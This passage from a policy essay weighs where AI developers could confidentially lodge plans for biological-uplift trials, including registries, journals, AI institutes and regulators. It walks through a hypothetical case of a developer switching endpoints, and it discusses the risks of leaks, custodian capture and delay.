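Two suggestions from the 2015 discussion would suit uplift trials better than the rule COS chose. Chambers proposed letting researchers postpone the opening date as often as they liked, while the registry published each new date and the reason for it. Macartan Humphreys, a political scientist, suggested that teams wanting unusually long privacy could show their plan confidentially to a governance board. He also suggested opening every plan after 12 months unless its authors asked for more time, so that abandoned studies would become public by default.

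Nosek pointed out that researchers who could never publish a plan could still keep dated files in a private OSF project. But according to *OSF is Changing*, from the Center for Open Science (COS), users won't be able to create new projects from 16 November 2026, and existing ones will become read-only after 19 February 2027. COS expects to remove private projects later, with 12 months' notice. Preregistration will continue, but keeping the full service would have cost $4–5 million a year, which COS doesn't expect to raise. A custodian of dangerous protocols may need to keep them for decades, so its agreement with depositors should name who takes over the files if its money runs out.

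Data Colada, the blog Simonsohn writes with colleagues, confirms that AsPredicted has no such limit. A developer that hid an unwelcome trial could therefore hide the trial's plan as well.

The American Economic Association's registry gives researchers more control over what the public sees. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *FAQs*, researchers can hide selected fields until the trial is complete and upload confidential documents that the registry never shares without their permission. The registry keeps every version of an entry, but if someone replaces an uploaded document, it shows only that the document changed. Readers have to compare the two versions themselves to see what is different, and they can't do that if the document is confidential.

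Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026), for example, registered their plan for *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* on 22 January, ten days before the trial was due to start. Readers of the public entry can see the dates, the arms and the primary outcomes, but not details of the design. The entry has a notice that some information isn't public and a button for requesting it.

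Even the public part leaves questions open about false positives and sample size. It names four primary outcomes, so if they were independent and the tool did nothing, the chance of at least one false positive would be 19 per cent. It plans for 128 participants but says that a smaller effect might require up to 786, and that the sample size "will be sensitive to the observed effect size". A team could read that as permission to add people after looking at the results. The hidden part may well settle both points, but the public can't check.

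The registry's staff review entries against the registry's own criteria for inclusion before publishing them, usually within two to five business days. They don't press researchers very hard for the missing parts. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *AEA RCT Registry*, an automated email reminds researchers to publish the hidden fields when a trial reaches its end date. The registry's power comes mainly from the association's journals, because economists must register field experiments before submitting them, according to ZBW's *AEA RCT Registry*. An AI developer that publishes in its own system card has no such reason to register.

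Research software routinely lets people restrict who can open a file. Figshare's *Embargoes and restricted access publishing* describes how institutions can limit embargoed files to named groups of users or to people on certain computer networks. These restrictions would be enough for a commercially sensitive analysis plan, but not for instructions that could help someone make a weapon.

### Ethics boards and journals

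Ethics boards already have many of the files, including those for the Active Site and Los Alamos trials. But few boards have a statistician with time to reread a protocol once the report is out, and the Danish committees are a poor precedent. Ethics boards would be more useful for confirming the date and version of the protocol they approved.

Of all the candidates, journals come closest to having a duty to compare the finished article with the protocol. In a registered report, the journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and accepts the article in principle, whatever the results. Reviewers later check the finished article against the plan. One journal's *Registered Reports Guidelines* asks authors to deposit the accepted protocol in a repository, either publicly or under a private embargo until they submit the finished article. The embargo option is already a form of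 confidential preregistration in which reviewers read the protocol.

It would suit some uplift trials run by universities. But the same guidelines call for authors to share their raw data and study materials, which they couldn't do with hazardous tasks, and few journals could vet reviewers for access to them. The journal also can't make a developer publish.

*Preregistration*, a guide for journal editors, advises against accepting documents that researchers host themselves and asks for plans that are time-stamped and read-only. A dated file on a developer's own server wouldn't meet that standard.

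### Industry bodies, outside evaluators and governments

The Frontier Model Forum has the expertise and its members' trust, and it could make depositing plans a condition of membership. It could also run the public list of trials and pay for the service. But because its members are the companies whose models are being tested, it shouldn't choose the reviewers or decide what they may say.

Specialist evaluators know more about the tasks than any registry does. *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, tries to stay independent. SecureBio refuses funding that depends on the results and keeps control of the analysis and the public report. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to redact confidential business information. A reviewer of sealed plans could adopt the same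 rules with little change, but it would also have to decline to review trials it had helped design.

An evaluator can only check what a developer shows it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that access varies between developers and that companies often decide the scope of the testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things an evaluator may lack: access to the model, information about it, and time. Comparing a study's plan with its report takes information and time but no access to the model, so a developer that won't let outsiders probe its model has less reason to refuse this comparison.

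Some developers already promise to consult outsiders about their evaluation methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these promises and gives one developer 25 per cent for third-party vetting of its protocols. That developer had agreed to seek outside input "as deemed appropriate". The paper recommends that it make the vetting compulsory, name the organisations and have them validate the protocols. A deposit agreement could require all three.

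The British and American AI institutes are the most natural custodians for dangerous files because they are independent of any one company and their governments already know how to store secrets. But they work with developers largely by agreement, so a developer that disliked a finding might share less next time.

| Possible custodian | Independent of the developer? | Suited to hazardous files? | Can it require a deposit? | Must it compare plan and report? |
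|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSF | Yes | No, everything opens within four years | No | No |
| AsPredicted | Yes | No | No | No |
| American Economic Association's registry | Yes | No | Only for its journals | No |
| Ethics board | Usually | Sometimes | Yes, for research it oversees | No |
| Journal offering registered reports | Yes | Rarely | Only if the team wants to publish there | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Possibly | Through its membership terms | No |
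| British and American AI institutes | Yes | Yes | Only by agreement | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Possibly | It receives reports, but after testing | No |
| Outside auditor | Depends on who pays | Depends on the firm | Only by contract | If the contract requires it |

None of the candidates in the table does well in every column, which is an argument for splitting the work. A registry could publish the dates, a government institute could store the protocol, and reviewers from a third organisation could compare it with the report. The power to require a deposit still has to come from law or from somebody whose cooperation the developer needs.

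### What developers already have to file

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators then presume compliance, which saves signatories paperwork. The duties the code covers include evaluating models for systemic risk, and uplift trials are one way to do that.

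Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report covers how the developer identified and analysed the risks, what it did about them, and what external evaluators found. But a developer can file the report long after testing. It could run its trial in March, choose its endpoint in April, file in May and still meet the deadline. Because the report would be dated after the trial, its date would not help the AI Office detect outcome switching.

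The code also requires evaluations by independent outsiders. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can show that its model is as safe as one that already complies, or if it fails to find a qualified evaluator. Charnock and colleagues add that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out a general principle that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art. If several developers began lodging their trial plans in advance, the AI Office could argue on that basis that the rest should too, without waiting for a new law.

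American state laws have put more weight on disclosure and record-keeping. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new model, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore read the redacted text later, but couldn't find out whether the developer wrote its analysis plan before the trial, because the law doesn't require one.

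The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Even the original wording concerned tests used in an assessment, so it might not have covered a trial that a developer ran and then ignored.

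A small amendment to any of these laws could require the model report to list the deposit number and date of every uplift trial of that model, with a signed statement that there were no others. The regulator could then punish a false statement as a breach, even if it had never seen the plan.

### Plans that need approval first

The Pentagon has a stricter arrangement for weapons. By law, operational testing of a major weapons programme can't begin until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has approved the test plan in writing. Before the programme can go into full production, the director must report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic conditions, so the government can still act on the director's opinion. The same office reviews the plan and the results, and it handles classified material.

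An AI equivalent would need a law or a contract that made release depend on the reviewers' report. Reviewers would also share the blame for a bad plan they had approved, so they might be slow to admit that the trial measured the wrong thing. A custodian that only confirms a plan is specific avoids this conflict, but it can't stop a developer from filing a precise plan for a useless trial.

Drug regulation has a voluntary version, which companies use because they benefit from it. In a special protocol assessment, a company sends the FDA the protocol for a planned trial, and the agency aims to respond within 45 days. If they agree in writing on the design, the FDA can't change the agreement once the trial has begun unless the company consents or an important scientific problem comes to light. The company learns in advance what its trial could prove, though approval isn't guaranteed.

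AI developers might accept a similar exchange. A government institute could agree that a trial with a certain endpoint, sample size and rule-out threshold would count as good evidence against dangerous uplift. This would give the developer a reason to deposit its plan early and make it hard for either side to reinterpret the result. The agreement should lapse if the model changes substantially, since a threshold that suits one model may be too lenient for the next.

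When European drug regulators opened their clinical trials database in 2022, they let sponsors delay publishing the protocol and other documents for up to seven years after a trial ended, to protect commercial secrets. In 2024 the European Medicines Agency abolished these deferrals and let sponsors redact confidential passages instead. It expected patients and researchers to get information sooner, and sponsors to find the system simpler. The equivalent for an uplift trial is to publish the protocol with the tasks redacted, rather than withhold all of it for years.

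### A trial from deposit to public notice

Suppose the imaginary developer runs a second trial, with 200 trained biologists and a task too dangerous to publish. The primary endpoint is the share of participants who get past one step where most attempts fail. Naming that step would show an attacker where to focus their effort. In the plan, the developer promises stricter safeguards if the model raises that share by at least ten percentage points.

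1. On 1 February, the developer deposits the protocol, the analysis program and the salts with a government institute. It includes the sentence it will publish for each possible result. A registry lists the trial's number, its size, its expected end date and the commitment, and the institute checks that the code matches the file.
2. Two reviewers from another organisation read the plan. They ask how the markers will settle disagreements, which the developer had left out. It lodges a corrected version on 12 February, and the first one stays on file.
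3. The first biologist starts on 1 March. The recruitment firm, rather than the developer, sends the custodian the date of the first signed consent form.
4. On 20 March one of the markers falls ill and the developer replaces her. It lodges an amendment with the reason and a statement that nobody involved has seen scores by arm. The public entry shows the date of the amendment but not its content.
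5. By 30 April the markers have finished. The team deposits a locked copy of the scores. Only then does an independent statistician tell the analysts who was in which arm and send the custodian a signed, dated note of the unblinding.
6. On 10 May the developer submits its draft report with a list of every departure from the plan. The OSF's help page *Preregistration* calls such a list a "Transparent Changes" document. It also tells researchers to report every planned test and label any unplanned ones.
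7. The reviewers separately check each claim in the report against the plan, and run the deposited program on the locked scores.

The draft reports that biologists with the model scored 61 on average and those without it 60, and concludes that there was no meaningful uplift. But the plan lists the average score as a secondary endpoint. The primary endpoint was getting past the critical step, which 25 of 100 people did with the model and 10 of 100 did without it. That gain of 15 percentage points is enough to trigger the stricter safeguards. No amendment to the plan mentions a change of endpoint.

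The reviewers send the developer their finding on 17 May and give it five days to reply. It might point to a passage they misread, as some psychologists did when Claesen and colleagues checked their plans. If it has no answer, the registry publishes this on 24 May:

> The primary endpoint in the report differs from the one lodged on 12 February, and no amendment records the change. The result on the lodged endpoint met the plan's condition for stricter safeguards.

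A reader learns not to rely on the reassuring headline without learning anything about the dangerous step. A developer is most likely to resist the last sentence, so the deposit agreement should fix the possible wordings before anybody has a result to protect. The regulator gets the full account, including the endpoint's name.

The developer could instead correct the draft and lead with the critical step. The notice should then say that the report matches the plan after one correction, because a developer that could withdraw a switched endpoint without anyone finding out would lose nothing by trying to switch one.

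The same agreement sets out who can see what:

| Who | What they may open | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The trial's existence, dates, size and number of amendments | From the day of deposit |
| The public | The endpoint, tests, thresholds and stopping rule, with hazardous words removed | When the report appears, or on a fixed date if it doesn't |
| Reviewers | The whole plan and every version | Before the first participant starts |
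| Reviewers | The locked scores and the draft report | After unblinding, before release |
| Regulators | Any part of the file | On request, and automatically after an adverse notice |
| Replicators | The tasks, marking scheme and analysis program | After the report, if they can store them as securely as the custodian |

Replicators need the analysis program as well as the written plan. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a large project in which researchers reanalysed published data using other defensible methods. Their conclusions agreed with the original in 74 per cent of cases, but their estimates closely matched in only 34 per cent. A replicator who got a different figure in an uplift trial would want to know whether the participants had behaved differently or whether she had analysed the data differently.

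### Leaks, capture, delay and unread files

Each extra copy of a dangerous protocol increases the risk of theft. The custodian could reduce that risk by holding an encrypted file while a second organisation holds the key, and by having reviewers read the protocol in a secure room. For the most hazardous tasks, the file could stay on the developer's premises and the reviewers could travel to it. The developer could then destroy the file, but couldn't alter it without being noticed. Developers also have to weigh the risk of theft from a custodian against the risk in how they store such files now, because a protocol is already less secret if recruiters, markers and contractors have handled it.

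Capture is harder to prevent, because a custodian may start to protect the companies it depends on without being told to. SecureBio's funding rules would help, and so would choosing reviewers by lot from an approved list. Developers could also pay a fixed fee at deposit, before anyone knows the result. Governments can weaken a custodian too. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered cuts that left the Pentagon's testing office with about half its staff but the same legal duties. If separate organisations handle the registry, storage and review, no single budget cut or friendly appointment can disable all three.

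A developer with a release date will worry that the comparison will delay it. Reviewers read the plan before the report arrives, so they can do most of their work before the trial ends. Goldacre and colleagues' comparisons took hours, and the example above allows two weeks, including the developer's reply. The agreement can set a deadline after which the developer may release the model even if the reviewers haven't finished. The registry then records that the comparison is unfinished. If the developer caused the delay by sending its report just before release, the registry should record that instead.

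The most likely failure is that nobody reads the files. Ruben Arslan, another psychologist in the 2015 discussion, doubted that opening old plans would achieve much if it happened quietly. He wanted registries to draw attention to studies with no progress update, and thought researchers should feel no shame in reporting that they were still collecting data. An uplift registry could do this with little effort. Only seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues covered looked at worst-case misuse, so even a busy year might bring no more than a few dozen plans. Each plan would have named reviewers and a due date from the start, and its public entry would show "report overdue" the day after the developer missed that date. The reviewers would get their fee when they published a notice, whatever its contents.
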